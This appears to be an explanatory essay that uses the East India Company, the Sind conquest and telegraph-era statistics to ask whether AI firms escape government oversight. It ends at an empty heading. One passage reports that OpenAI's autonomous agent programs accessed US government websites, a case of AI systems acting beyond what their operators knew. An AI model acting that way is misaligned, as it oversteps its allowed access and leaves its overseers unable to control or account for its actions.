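# Communication distance and the independence of chartered companies: does anything equivalent shield AI firms from government oversight?

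## What is being compared, and who oversaw whom?

The English East India Company conquered and governed much of India before the British state took over its territories in 1858. It was one of several chartered companies, which were trading companies that European states created by formal grant, with exclusive rights in some part of the world and often powers to wage war, make treaties and govern. In 2026 a number of writers compared it to frontier AI developers, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The supposed similarity is that private companies are gaining power that their own governments struggle to check.

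The company's people in Asia acted for months before London could hear of it or answer, and accounts of their independence often put that delay first. An official in Washington can telephone an AI firm in San Francisco and get an answer within minutes, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. The objection has force only if slow communication really did produce the company's independence and nothing else now makes governments late. It also assumes that the company's people in Asia held positions comparable to those of the people an official can now telephone, and mostly they did not.

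### A company in London and its servants in Asia

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, granting a group of City of London merchants the monopoly of English trade in all of Asia and the Pacific. Qatar Digital Library's *Brief History English East India Company 1600–1858* describes how the company operated. It kept trading posts, called factories, in Asia. When its ships sailed for home, employees called factors stayed behind to sell the remaining stock and buy the next year's cargo. Councils at the main settlements managed the smaller factories and took instructions from the Court of Directors, an elected committee of 24 in London that answered to the shareholders. These instructions covered politics and administration as well as trade, and travelled on the company's own ships. The employees in Asia, from junior traders to governors, were called company servants.

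The historian William Dalrymple writes that for much of the 18th century the head office had as few as 35 staff, in a building five windows wide (New York Times, August 2026; published in India by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*).

For a century and a half before 1754, the directors of the East India Company resisted every move by their employees towards territory or Indian politics, according to Parker's *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790* (1977). But war between Britain and France spread to India in the mid-1740s, and in 1757 the company seized control of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and this revenue helped pay for more soldiers. By 1803, on Dalrymple's figures, the company had a private army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the British Army.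 Parliament tightened its supervision of the company with Acts in 1773 and 1784, and ended the company's rule after the uprising of 1857.

### Three tiers of delegation

Economists and political scientists analyse such arrangements as relations between principals and agents. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have other aims. For example, the Royal African Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa, was the principal, and a Captain Atwell was its agent. Atwell landed 40 enslaved people in Barbados to sell for his own profit. The company found out from some of his crew and fined him.

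That case comes from Norton's (2015) *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*. The Royal African Company was smaller and less successful than the company in India, but the analysis carries over. Norton objects to studying one principal-agent pair at a time. The company was a principal to its factors in Africa and also an agent of the Crown, which had given it the monopoly and expected the realm to benefit. Having to please the Crown limited what the company could do with its factors.

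The East India Company had three tiers of authority, with Crown and Parliament at the top, the directors in the middle, and the company's servants in Asia at the bottom. Contemporaries saw problems both in the state's oversight of the directors and in the directors' control of the servants. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* records that in the debates of 1773 the prime minister, Lord North, complained of "Directors incapable of governing" the company's territory. The politician Edmund Burke later wrote, in a text reprinted in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*, that the aims of that year's Act included enforcing the directors' authority over the servants abroad and supplying the ministers of the Crown with constant information.

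Only the link between the East India Company's directors and its staff overseas crossed an ocean. The directors met in Leadenhall Street, about an hour's walk or less from Westminster, so a minister could get an answer from them the same day. Often the minister did not need to send for them, because some of them sat in Parliament. By Dalrymple's count, more than a fifth of the directors did so at some point, and around 40% of Parliament's members held company shares.

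This closeness could either restrict a company or help it get its way. Norton argues that the Royal African Company kept up costly forts and sold to West Indian planters on long credit, at the expense of its own profits, largely because it had to show the Crown that its monopoly served the nation. On this account, the Crown shaped what the company did thousands of miles away. The East India Company got its way more often, partly by buying influence, and a parliamentary investigation in 1693 found it guilty of bribery. Slow ships cannot directly explain whatever freedom its directors had from ministers who were close by. But they do explain some of what ministers didn't know, since directors could not pass on news from Calcutta that had not yet reached them.

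Some studies of empire leave out the middle tier, the company directors at home who stood between the government and the people on the frontier. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about conquests that nobody in the capital had ordered, treats political leaders as the principals and everyone on the frontier as agents, whether they were soldiers, officials or members of chartered companies. That division suits a study of who seized territory without permission, but it suits a comparison with AI firms less well, because AI firms most resemble the directors it omits. *When Principals Become Agents*, a chapter on the French chartered companies, examines the directors at home as agents with purposes of their own.

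### Where an AI firm fits

The chief executive of an AI firm runs a head office in the country whose government oversees it, and often sees that country's politicians. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest firms had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" commitment, which President Trump also signed. Their position resembles that of the directors, who were an hour's walk from Westminster, rather than that of a governor in Calcutta. The familiar contrast between the slow ship and the instant message therefore compares the bottom tier of the old chain with the middle tier of the new one. The difference in distance between directors and executives is small, and being within easy reach of government did not by itself put either group under its control. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the White House commitment left audits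 to the firms' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

An AI firm's employees correspond to the chartered companies' servants in that they work under the firm's orders, though usually in the same building or a short flight away. The AI system itself is a looser equivalent. Developers now sell programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the industry calls them "agents", which invites confusion with the older meaning of the term. Görgen reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that such programs of its own had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of that year. The comparison is limited, because an AI model isn't seeking a private fortune as company servants in Bengal could, and its operator can send it a command instantly. But it does show that a firm may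 not know what its own system is doing, in addition to the government not knowing what the firm knows.

The two also differ in their relationship to the state. The company held powers delegated by the Crown, and its servants had orders from London which they could act ahead of or ignore. An AI firm mostly has no instructions from the state. It decides what to build, within rules the state sets, so it is more a regulated party than an agent. The rules so far lean towards disclosure. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported, on the principle that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Because an AI firm has few orders to obey, the useful questions are what the government can find out and what it can stop.

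Government contracts are the main exception, and a dispute over one of them shows how much the form of disobedience has changed. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to permit the use of its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, refused. The president then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, the Defense Department labeled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Each side knew the other's position, whereas a governor in Calcutta who disliked an instruction could avoid openly refusing it by acting before it arrived or saying that circumstances had changed.

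### What a delay consists of

*Inadvertent Expansion* argues that delegation goes wrong only when the agent both wants something different from the principal and knows things the principal does not. The second condition is called an information asymmetry, a term that also applies to a regulated firm and its regulator. Russian officers in 19th-century Central Asia are a clear case. They urged their government to let them advance, and it could judge the request only from their own reports.

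Faster mail would not have removed that asymmetry. It is separate from reply time, the time between sending a message and receiving an answer. Commodore George Lambert set off a war in Burma on his own initiative in 1852, when London had to wait about four months for a reply to a message. Reply time between Washington and an AI firm is a matter of minutes.

An overseer has to worry about what a firm or agent can do before the overseer learns of it, decides, and makes the decision effective. Neither term quite captures this oversight gap. Suppose a developer uses a new model inside the firm for three months before any official knows it exists, and officials need another month to agree on an order and have it obeyed. The gap then includes everything the model does in those four months, even though every message arrived instantly.

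The length of the gap is a sum of three parts:

time to learn + time to decide + time to take effect

On a sailing route, the first part includes a voyage home and the third a voyage out, so the total can never be much shorter than the reply time, even if the government reads its letters at once and decides the same day. A short reply time removes this minimum, but officials may still receive no report, lack the staff to understand one, or lack the legal power to act on it. Because of the telephone, AI firms do not have the same gap as company servants, but they may have one of similar size for other reasons.

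### Who draws the comparison today

Dalrymple's essay, the most prominent recent version of the comparison, is about corporate money and power and does not discuss slow communication. It opens with the 1788 impeachment of Warren Hastings, the company's governor-general in Bengal, and calls him the Elon Musk of 18th-century London. Later it likens Musk's refusal to provide satellite coverage near Crimea in 2022 to the Court of Directors deciding, from Leadenhall Street, whether to fight, befriend or bribe an Indian ruler. Musk is thus compared first to the governor-general in Calcutta and then to the directors in London. This doesn't weaken an argument about lobbying, but it obscures the distance between the two cities, which is the issue here. The image of directors choosing their wars is also hard to reconcile with Parker's account, in which they spent generations telling the company's servants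 to keep out of politics.

Dalrymple is fairly confident that governments can still control AI firms, and cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that the American state keeps the upper hand when it chooses to use it. Parliament needed 85 years and three interventions to bring the East India Company under control, which the essay attributes to the company's lobby, without mentioning distance by sea. Shorter pieces likewise start from the company's state-like powers. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) cites its coinage and taxes, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) cites its taxes, armies and courts.

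*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, makes a more systematic comparison between the East India companies and space firms, above all SpaceX. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025. The paper identifies five common features: a mixture of commercial and state purposes, a legal vacuum, monopoly, a blurred line between public and private interest, and rivalry between states that makes each government reluctant to restrain its own champion. Distance appears only as the limit of "effective sovereign reach", the point past which a state's law and enforcement stop working. Message delay plays no part in the comparison, and it could hardly matter when a satellite in low orbit responds to its operator in a fraction of a second.

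Marcuzzi and Terzi add that the same dynamics may apply to AI, though some transfer better than others. An AI firm's offices and many of its data centres are in its home country and subject to that country's courts, so the legal vacuum is at most a shortage of specific rules. Two other parts of the argument, firms' superior knowledge and governments' dependence on them, don't require a frontier. The firms that get to space first will know more about working there than any government does. When President Trump threatened in 2025 to cut SpaceX's contracts, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. They exchanged these threats almost instantly, but the speed gave the government no extra leverage.

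Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, warn against reading such episodes purely as a struggle between states and companies. In their framework, which they apply to cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, states and AI companies can strengthen each other as well as erode each other's power. The history supports this view. According to Norton, the Royal African Company failed its shareholders but greatly benefited the English empire.

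*The Invisible Charter*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that AI developers are repeating the East India Company's path from trade to rule, but at the speed of an HTTP request (the message a browser sends to fetch a web page) rather than a sailing ship. The paper is about countries that import AI and lack the capacity to audit, replicate or refuse it. Their counterpart in the company's history is Bengal, not Britain. Faster ships would have made Bengal's position worse by extending the company's power there more quickly, but they could only have helped the government in Britain, which relied on ships to receive news and send orders.

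## How long did orders from London take, and what did agents do meanwhile?

In the 1610s a ship took about half a year to sail from England to Surat, the port in western India where the East India Company had its largest factory in the Mughal Empire. A reply took longer than two voyages, and could take two years, because the winds allowed ships to leave only at certain times of year. Around 1800, when mail still went around the Cape of Good Hope, the usual wait in India for a reply from England was two and a half years, according to Huttenback (1962), *British Relations with Sind 1799-1843*. By the 1840s, on Huttenback's figures, sending mail by steamship through the Red Sea, with a land crossing in Egypt, had cut the wait to a year, and occasionally to three months.

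Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, gives exact dates for one exchange in 1844. The Speaker of the House of Commons wrote to the governor-general in Calcutta on 14 February. The governor-general acknowledged the letter on 29 April, and the Speaker read his answer to the House on 7 June, 114 days after writing. The letter only passed on a vote of thanks, so the reply needed little thought. The year that Huttenback gives as typical probably includes the time officials spent deciding. The figure for 1852 in the table comes from *Inadvertent Expansion*.

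| Period | Route | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1610s | Sail, around the Cape | Up to about two years |
| About 1800 | Sail, around the Cape | Usually two and a half years |
| 1840s | Steam, by the Red Sea | About a year, sometimes three months |
| February to June 1844 | Steam, by the Red Sea | 114 days |
| 1852 | London to Burma and back | About four months |

Most of the improvement therefore came before the telegraph, since the first line between Britain and India opened in 1870. Correspondence beyond Calcutta added to the delay. In the early 1840s the governor-general usually waited another three weeks for an answer from Sind, on the lower Indus, and he still waited twelve days when he moved up to Ferozepore, near the north-western frontier.

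### Governing by letter

In *Methods*, a chapter on how the directors managed affairs in Asia, Bowen (2009) describes the company's head office as largely people reading, drafting and copying long documents. The directors required regular, detailed reports from each settlement, which came home on the company's ships, and they questioned returning employees in person. They used this information to form a view of events and write a despatch of instructions and orders. Clerks copied it, and the next suitable ship took it out. The senders and recipients had sometimes never met.

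By the time a despatch arrived, the situation it dealt with was at least one full voyage out of date, and usually two. Bowen writes that the directors accepted that their view of Asia would always be at least several months old, but still worked hard to make it complete and accurate. That was good enough for setting general policy, choosing governors and judging conduct afterwards, but of little use for urgent decisions such as whether to fight a neighbouring ruler.

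The company also tried to get its news sooner. Qatar Digital Library's *Correspondence with the Indian Governments 1785 to 1803 respecting Deficiency of Intelligence* describes a file of letters about gaps in the news from India ("intelligence" here means information in general). Some of the file concerns the use of private individuals to carry official correspondence. It also lists despatches that came overland, with the date, the department concerned, and whether each travelled by Aleppo or Baghdad, so the company had a route besides the Cape and someone was keeping track of what came by it.

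The Act of 1784 added another stage in London by creating the Board of Control, through which the government supervised the company's Indian policy. The Board drafted secret letters on matters such as war and diplomacy, and a Secret Committee of the directors sent them to India. By the 1840s, an order from London on these matters was therefore likely to be the work of ministers, although it went out in the company's name.

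### A preacher sent home from Surat

The case of William Lesk shows how the directors could act on a written report once they had it. Lesk, the company's preacher at Surat, arrived there in August 1615. The English had no fort in the town and traded by permission of the Mughal authorities. The directors knew that Englishmen there were often disorderly, and they wanted a clergyman who would set a better example. The problem was still serious when Lesk arrived. Prince Khurram, the emperor's son, complained to the new English ambassador, who had come out in the same fleet as Lesk, about Englishmen drinking and fighting in the streets.

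In January 1617 seven employees at Surat drew up a list of charges against Lesk. They accused him of visiting brothels, fighting while drunk, paying a prostitute in counterfeit money and striking Thomas Kerridge, the head of the factory. The men who could vouch for each charge signed their names under it. Lesk at first agreed to leave quietly. He then whipped an Indian broker, who threatened to go to the town's governor. Lesk also came looking for Kerridge with a knife. The employees wrote and signed a second account and put him on a ship for England.

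Lesk reached Plymouth in late August and wrote to the directors before leaving the ship. He described a factory run by riotous young men with nobody to control them, and accused the ships' captains of trading on their own account. He chose complaints that would appeal to the directors, who preferred older employees and blamed earlier trouble on "young green heads". The directors did not see the signed charges until early October. Before then, they heard rumours from both sides, including a story that the men at Surat had planted a woman in the house to ruin Lesk.

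When the directors questioned Lesk, he denied some of the charges outright and others so weakly that he half admitted them. Thomas Mitford, who had worked at Surat and happened to have come home in the same fleet, supported the accusers. His support and the written evidence convinced the directors, who condemned Lesk in private.

But the directors did not see the case as the men at Surat had. The men had to explain to readers in London why it mattered that one of the women was a street sweeper's wife, whom higher-caste Indians would not touch. They feared that the English would lose their permission to trade if there was a public scandal. The directors, among investors and critics at home, were more afraid of embarrassment. They did not report Lesk to the church authorities, and they let him keep about £300 worth of goods that he had brought back against the rules, provided he paid the freight.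 Later that month a London publisher registered one of his sermons, with a title page advertising his service to the company, which would have made punishing him publicly even more awkward. Faster ships would have brought the charges to London sooner, but would not have made the directors see the quarrel as the men in Surat did.

### The conquest of Sind

In 1843 a British general conquered Sind, now a province of Pakistan, although London had approved a policy of taking no more territory. Several related princes, called amirs, had ruled Sind under treaties with the British. In April 1842 the new governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, had written that further expansion would strain British India's finances and endanger its stability, and the Secret Committee had warmly agreed.

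That September Ellenborough changed course and decided to impose a new treaty on the amirs. He accused some of them of plotting against the British during the recent war in Afghanistan. The main evidence was a set of intercepted letters, and British officers disagreed about whether all were genuine. Ellenborough left that judgement to General Sir Charles Napier, the new commander in Sind, and authorised him to use force if necessary. In November Ellenborough also closed the political department in Sind, whose officers had sent him information independently of the army. The Duke of Wellington told him that the Cabinet disliked how much he was leaving to Napier.

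Napier understood that slow mail gave him freedom to act. He wrote that he hoped to find excuses for doing so on his own responsibility and "going right before there is time to set me wrong". The table shows events in India alongside what people in London were doing at the time.

| Date | In India | In London |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1842 | Draft treaties demanding territory reach Napier | |
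| 11 January 1843 | Napier blows up a deserted fort belonging to one of the amirs, without a declaration of war | |
| 5 February | | Lord Fitzgerald, president of the Board of Control, advises Ellenborough to avoid hostilities in Sind |
| 10 February | | A member of Parliament gives notice of a question on whether armed interference would be justified |
| 12 February | All but one of the amirs have signed the treaty, and Napier keeps advancing | |
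| 14 February | Baluchi soldiers attack the British residency at Hyderabad, the capital of lower Sind | |
| 17 February | Napier defeats the amirs' army at Miani | |
| 26 March | Napier defeats the last important amir still fighting | |
| 6 May | | *The Times* attacks Ellenborough's conduct |
| 12 June | | The prime minister says he still lacks full information |
| August | The government of India formally announces the annexation | |

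Fitzgerald wrote his warning twelve days before the battle, and no mail of the period could have delivered it in time. The question in the Commons also came too late. Hansard records that Sir E. Colebrooke meant to ask the following Monday whether the amirs had broken their treaty of 1839, but by then they had signed a new one.

Napier had the facts he needed when he kept marching after the amirs had given way, so distance from London doesn't explain his decision. Major James Outram, who was negotiating with the amirs at Hyderabad, was close enough to write to him daily. Outram reported that the amirs were signing, that the advance was terrifying them, and that a halt would probably keep the peace. Napier disagreed and answered that he would attack any armed body he met.

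Ellenborough, several hundred miles away, didn't have those facts, partly because of Napier. Napier promised to forward the notes of Outram's meetings, in which the amirs denied the charges against them, but did not. His report of the battle said the amirs had signed on the 14th, two days after the real date, which made his advance look more reasonable. The notes reached the Board of Control only because Outram had sent a copy to the governor of Bombay, who passed it on. When the Secret Committee asked Ellenborough why he had withheld them, he replied that he had never heard of them, so London, thousands of miles away, knew more about the meetings than he did. Napier's omission was exposed only after the war.

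News of the conquest had reached London by 6 May at the latest, 78 days after Miani and some three months before the formal annexation. At the speed of the Speaker's letter of 1844, an order sent in mid-May would have reached Calcutta by about the end of July, but none was sent. On 12 June, according to Hansard, the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, told the Commons that ministers had not yet sent their general views on Indian policy because their information was incomplete. He hoped they would go by the next mail. So some of the delay came from ministers waiting for a fuller account and deciding what to do. Even if they had sent an order earlier, the amirs would already have been captive and Napier governing their country when it arrived.

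Napier had presented his superiors with a fait accompli, an act completed without permission that they then had to accept or undo. Peel privately called the treatment of the amirs disgraceful. William Gladstone, who was in the Cabinet, later recalled that all its members had opposed the annexation. They kept Sind because, in Gladstone's words, "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the decision to the British lives already lost and the low risk of keeping the territory, since the local rulers were beaten and no other great power had a stake there. Peel also blamed time and distance for leaving the government no alternative.

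Ministers publicly defended actions they had disliked in private. In Hansard's *The Ameers of Scinde*, Emerson Tennent, who spoke for the Board of Control in the Commons, argued that the amirs' treachery had forced the British to act and that Ellenborough had never planned to annex the country. Lord Ripon, who had succeeded Fitzgerald at the Board, had written to Ellenborough about doubts over the justice of deposing the amirs. Hansard shows that in February 1844 he moved the thanks of the House of Lords to Napier and his army, taking care to say nothing that might cause disagreement.

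Accounts differ on how far the company itself protested. *Inadvertent Expansion* says the directors passed a resolution condemning Napier and calling for the return of the territory. The Victorian Web quotes a contemporary critic, Eastwick, who said the directors had called the war "uncalled-for, impolitic, and unjust". Huttenback, who cites the company's own printed debates, attributes nearly the same words to a motion by eight shareholders in November 1843, and says its supporters withdrew it the following February under government pressure. His more specific account is probably right, in which case the company never formally condemned the conquest.

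Historians also disagree about who was responsible for the conquest. *British Annexation of Sind in 1843* (2008) describes two main schools, one stressing Napier's hunger for glory and money and the other the search for a defensible frontier. Beasley, in *Napier motivations*, argues that Ellenborough wanted to use Napier to take the country, partly to close a distribution point for opium from Malwa in central India, and that Napier was unaware of this for a long time. If so, Napier was less of a rogue than he is usually portrayed, and Ellenborough, the governor-general, was the one who exceeded London's policy. Huttenback's evidence partly fits this, since Ellenborough had authorised force and approved Napier's threats as he made them. Either way, the government in London had no chance to refuse before the battle.

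### Burma in 1852

Nine years later, Commodore Lambert set off the Second Anglo-Burmese War, which ended with the British conquest of Lower Burma. By February 1853 Lord Aberdeen led a new government in London. He told the House of Lords that his ministers were strangers to the whole policy and conduct of the war, and that he accepted the previous government's approval of it. The wait for an answer had fallen from two years to four months, but that was still long enough for a naval officer to commit his country to a war.

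### What the directors could do about it

Because the directors could not correct people quickly, they tried to choose people who would need little supervision. In the company's early years they interviewed applicants and asked about their character as well as their experience. William Methwold, who applied in 1615, had served a nine-year apprenticeship, including five years in the Dutch port of Middelburg. He spoke Dutch and French and could keep accounts. The directors checked what others said of him and hired him, and he worked for the company for more than twenty years. Lesk had passed a harder test, preaching before them every Friday for a summer. But the directors could only observe applicants in London, where they were trying to get hired, and this was limited evidence of how they would behave in Surat.

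Careful selection also became harder as the empire grew. *Inadvertent Expansion* points out that there were far too many posts, many of them remote and unattractive, for anyone to vet each candidate properly. For senior posts, influence could matter more than suitability. Napier was about sixty when he went to India, had spent decades in minor commands, and owed the appointment to his brother's political connections.

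The early factors also had to sign bonds of between £100 and £500 before they sailed, which they could forfeit if they broke the company's terms. This could discourage small frauds, provided that the company could prove them, but it was a weak deterrent when the possible gain was much larger than the bond, as it could be in private trade. The gains from war could be even larger. Napier's share of the treasure captured in Sind was £70,000 by Huttenback's account and £60,000 by The Victorian Web's. As an army general, he did not serve under a factor's bond, but even a £500 bond would not have deterred him.

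The third remedy was to put someone in charge on the spot. The directors appointed a chief factor in each settlement and gave the commanders of their fleets authority over the men ashore. In 1610 they told one chief factor, Laurence Femell, to assemble his household for prayers every morning and evening and to prevent quarrels that might damage trade. A local superior could act the same day, but his powers came from instructions that people in London had written without knowing what would happen. Kerridge had ordered whippings and imprisonment for other offenders, but his instructions did not mention clergymen, and he put up with Lesk for months before sending him home.

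Napier's superior, Ellenborough, was also an agent whom the directors could not observe. He was supposed to supervise Napier, but he trusted him completely and removed the officials who might have contradicted him. In April 1844, fourteen months after Miani, the directors used their strongest power and recalled Ellenborough. Their official reasons were insubordination and his long absences from Bengal, though Huttenback thinks the real ones were the annexation and its cost. Napier stayed on as governor of Sind until 1847 and returned to India as commander-in-chief two years later.

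## Did slow communication cause unauthorised action?

In Sind and Burma, officers took advantage of slow mail to conquer territory without authorisation. Two cases can't show that slow mail caused unauthorised conquest in general, because other officers with equally slow mail waited for orders, and some within reach of a telegraph acted without them. For *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson listed the great powers' territorial gains from 1816 to 2014, tried to establish who had ordered each one, and recorded whether the territory had a telegraph station at the time. His is the most direct test of whether delay made agents independent.

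### Taking territory and keeping it

Anderson separates two decisions. Someone on the frontier takes territory without permission, and leaders in the capital then decide whether to keep it.

Slow mail lets an agent know more than his superiors, but it doesn't give him different aims, which unauthorised action also requires. Aims differ mostly because of the positions people hold. Ministers have to consider the whole empire, the other great powers and their opponents at home, so trouble on one distant border seems minor to them, while the officer stationed there finds it urgent. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general who annexed Sind, defended the conquest on these lines in October 1843, writing to Queen Victoria that the British in India had to remain supreme to exist and that any sign of hesitation would unite everyone there against them.

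Some agents also wanted promotion or glory. Most could expect their government to support them if things went badly, and people who expect a rescue take bigger risks, which economists call moral hazard.

When the news arrives, leaders face a fait accompli, and *Inadvertent Expansion* describes three pressures to accept it. One is that the agent has already spent much of what the conquest requires. Suppose ministers would order a conquest only if the territory were worth more than the lives and money needed to take and govern it. Once an officer has taken it, they cannot recover what he spent, so the territory only has to be worth more than what governing it will require. A cabinet can therefore have good reasons to keep a territory even if it would have been right to forbid the conquest.

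Domestic support is another pressure, because politicians, soldiers and the public tend to side with their countrymen abroad, whoever started the fight. Some agents planned for this. Cecil Rhodes acquired what became Rhodesia in 1890 without authorisation. He had deliberately recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to help if his expedition got into trouble.

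Leaders also worried about national honour, since giving up territory could look weak. When Tsar Nicholas I learned that an explorer had annexed the Amur basin on his own initiative in 1850, he said, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered."

But leaders also had an obvious reason to refuse, which was to discourage further disobedience. Anderson thinks this usually mattered less. Punishing a popular officer was politically damaging, and a public reversal would have shown that the government had lost control. Many disobedient agents received rewards instead.

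Leaders were most likely to refuse to keep territory seized without orders when they feared war with another power or severe economic isolation. François Garnier took Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, without orders from France in 1873. After his death, Paris returned it to the Vietnamese authorities because it worried about how Germany and Britain might react. Henri Rivière seized Tonkin again about ten years later, and this time French leaders kept it because they expected little trouble. A war with China followed, but *Inadvertent Expansion* explains the decision by the risks they expected at the time. A Russian general occupied the Ili region in Central Asia without permission, but Russian leaders gave it up nearly ten years later, in 1881, because they feared war with China.

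The speed of the mail has little effect on this second decision. Whether ministers learn of a finished conquest by telegram or by a letter four months later, soldiers have already died and the flag has been raised. Fast communication helps ministers most before the conquest, when they can still learn of a plan and forbid it.

### With and without a telegraph

Anderson counted a gain only if a great power used coercion to take foreign territory that someone else lived in or claimed, meant to keep it, and succeeded. He found 258 such gains, 254 of them by 1945. The four since then are China's conquests of Tibet and two island groups, and Russia's conquest of Crimea.

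He then classed an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had ordered or approved it in advance. He classed it as unauthorised only if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that no such approval existed. He could classify 251 of the gains, of which 55 (22%) were unauthorised. *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson, 2022), a journal article on the same subject, put the share at nearly 25%. The true figure may be higher, since embarrassed governments had reason to hide or destroy the records.

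Sorting the gains by whether the territory had a station connected to the world telegraph network gives these numbers:

| | Telegraph station | No telegraph station | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Ordered or approved in advance | 121 | 75 | 196 |
| Total | 131 | 120 | 251 |
| Share unauthorised | 8% | 38% | 22% |

The difference of 30 percentage points is large, but the telegraph may not explain it. The telegraph spread gradually from the middle of the 19th century, so territories with a station were mostly acquired later, when governments had changed in many other ways. Places near Europe also tended to get a line earlier than remote ones. The difference might therefore reflect when a territory was acquired, or how close it was to the capital.

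To deal with this, Anderson used a regression, which estimates the association with one factor while holding others constant. He controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, the geopolitical risk, whether the gain was part of a wider war, and several characteristics of the state that made it. A gain was still 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised if the territory had a telegraph station. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is about 7 points, so the data are consistent with a reduction of roughly 9 to 38 points.

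The result for distance matters most to the comparison with AI firms. Unauthorised gains were farther from the capital on average, at about 7,000 km compared with 5,500 km for other gains. But once Anderson accounted for the telegraph and the other factors, distance had no detectable effect of its own. The speed of communication seems to have mattered, rather than the distance. San Francisco is nearly 4,000 km from Washington, and on this evidence that distance should give an AI firm no independence.

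Controlling for year makes it less likely that the telegraph result just reflects a later, more orderly age. It doesn't rule this out, because the control assumes a steady trend and some of the relevant changes may have been sudden.

Low geopolitical risk was the only other factor clearly associated with unauthorised gains. Unauthorised gains made up 9% of risky gains and 32% of the rest, and the difference after controls was 14 percentage points. This result is less robust than the one for the telegraph. It loses statistical significance when the analysis controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised gains took place.

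If the telegraph estimate is right, slow communication would account for 23 percent of the 120 gains in places without a telegraph station, or about 28. Those places had 45 unauthorised gains, so other causes would account for the remaining 17. The uncertainty is wide, and the number due to slow communication could be anywhere from about 11 to all 45. Governments also directed most of their expansion in these places by letter, since they had ordered or approved 75 of the 120 gains in advance.

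### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is observational. Companies and governments built telegraph lines where they expected trade or had military interests, rather than at random. Ministers were probably watching those places more closely anyway, and the controls only partly account for this.

*Inadvertent Expansion* also leaves failed attempts out of its statistics because they are hard to find. If an officer seized a valley and the capital quietly told him to give it back, few historians would have had reason to mention it. Anderson acknowledges the problem and examines five refusals in detail, but five cases cannot show how often officers tried to seize territory.

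This omission makes it hard to say what effect the telegraph had. An officer with a telegraph might ask for permission and receive it, so the conquest still happens but counts as intentional. He might ask and be refused, or act anyway and quickly be ordered to withdraw, and then no conquest appears in the data. All three outcomes lower the unauthorised share, but only the last two would have made a difference to the people living in the territory.

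The dates limit what we can learn about the East India Company from these figures. By 1816 it had controlled Bengal for more than half a century. Seven of the 55 unauthorised gains came from its later wars and annexations in Asia, from the Maratha Empire in 1818 and Singapore in 1819 to Lower Burma in 1852. None of these places had a telegraph, so we cannot use the company's own record to compare fast and slow communication. Applying the result to the conquest of Bengal in 1757 is reasonable, since mail was even slower then, but it is an extrapolation.

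### The telegraph reaches India

The company never had a telegraph line to London while it governed India. Work on lines between the main Indian cities began in 1853, under the governor-general Lord Dalhousie (Headrick 2010, *A Double-Edged Sword*). A year later Dalhousie wrote that the government had communicated between Calcutta and Bombay in less than a day, which would once have taken a month.

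These telegraph lines gave Calcutta more control over its own officers but did little to increase London's control. When the uprising against British rule began in May 1857, British commanders used the telegraph to help crush it, but the first news of it took forty days to reach London.

The delay alarmed the British government enough that it signed a fifty-year contract for a cable through the Red Sea, but the cable broke before it carried any messages. In 1865 a land line through the Ottoman Empire connected Europe to a cable to India. Telegrams took more than six days on average, and a competing route through Russia and Persia took seventeen. Few of the operators knew English, so they often garbled the text. In 1870 a submarine cable from Suez to Bombay completed an all-British route and cut the time for a message to about six hours. By the end of the century, Headrick writes, most telegrams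 took an hour or two.

The telegraph made it harder for the governor-general (also titled Viceroy from 1858) to present London with a fait accompli. An opinion article in The Hindu argues that it brought the British administration in India "closer under the thumb of London" and left reform-minded officials less room to challenge the political order. So tighter control from London did not always mean more restraint or better government, since officials in India were sometimes more liberal than their superiors.

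Even with the telegraph, the Indian government remained close to independent of London in domestic matters, as long as it avoided large new expenses. The secretary of state, the minister responsible for India, mostly answered the questions it sent him. The number of questions depended partly on the Viceroy's character.

Ministers sometimes defended this discretion even in foreign affairs. In December 1878, shortly after British forces had invaded Afghanistan, members of the Commons asked about the dealings of the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, with the Afghan ruler. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that such matters rested "within the Viceroy's own discretion and competence", and that no official communication from the secretary of state had prompted Lytton's actions. The answer may have been convenient for a government that did not want to discuss the origins of a war.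 Either way, ministers could not have blamed slow mail, because the cable had opened eight years earlier.

Headrick's main argument is that the telegraph gave London more control over its officials but made it harder for those officials to control India. Because the telegraph was so expensive, the British opened it to paying customers, and Indian newspapers and nationalists came to depend on it too. When Lord Curzon announced in 1904 that he would divide Bengal, news of the protests travelled by mail and telegraph and helped the movement spread to other parts of India.

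### What faster messages left unsolved

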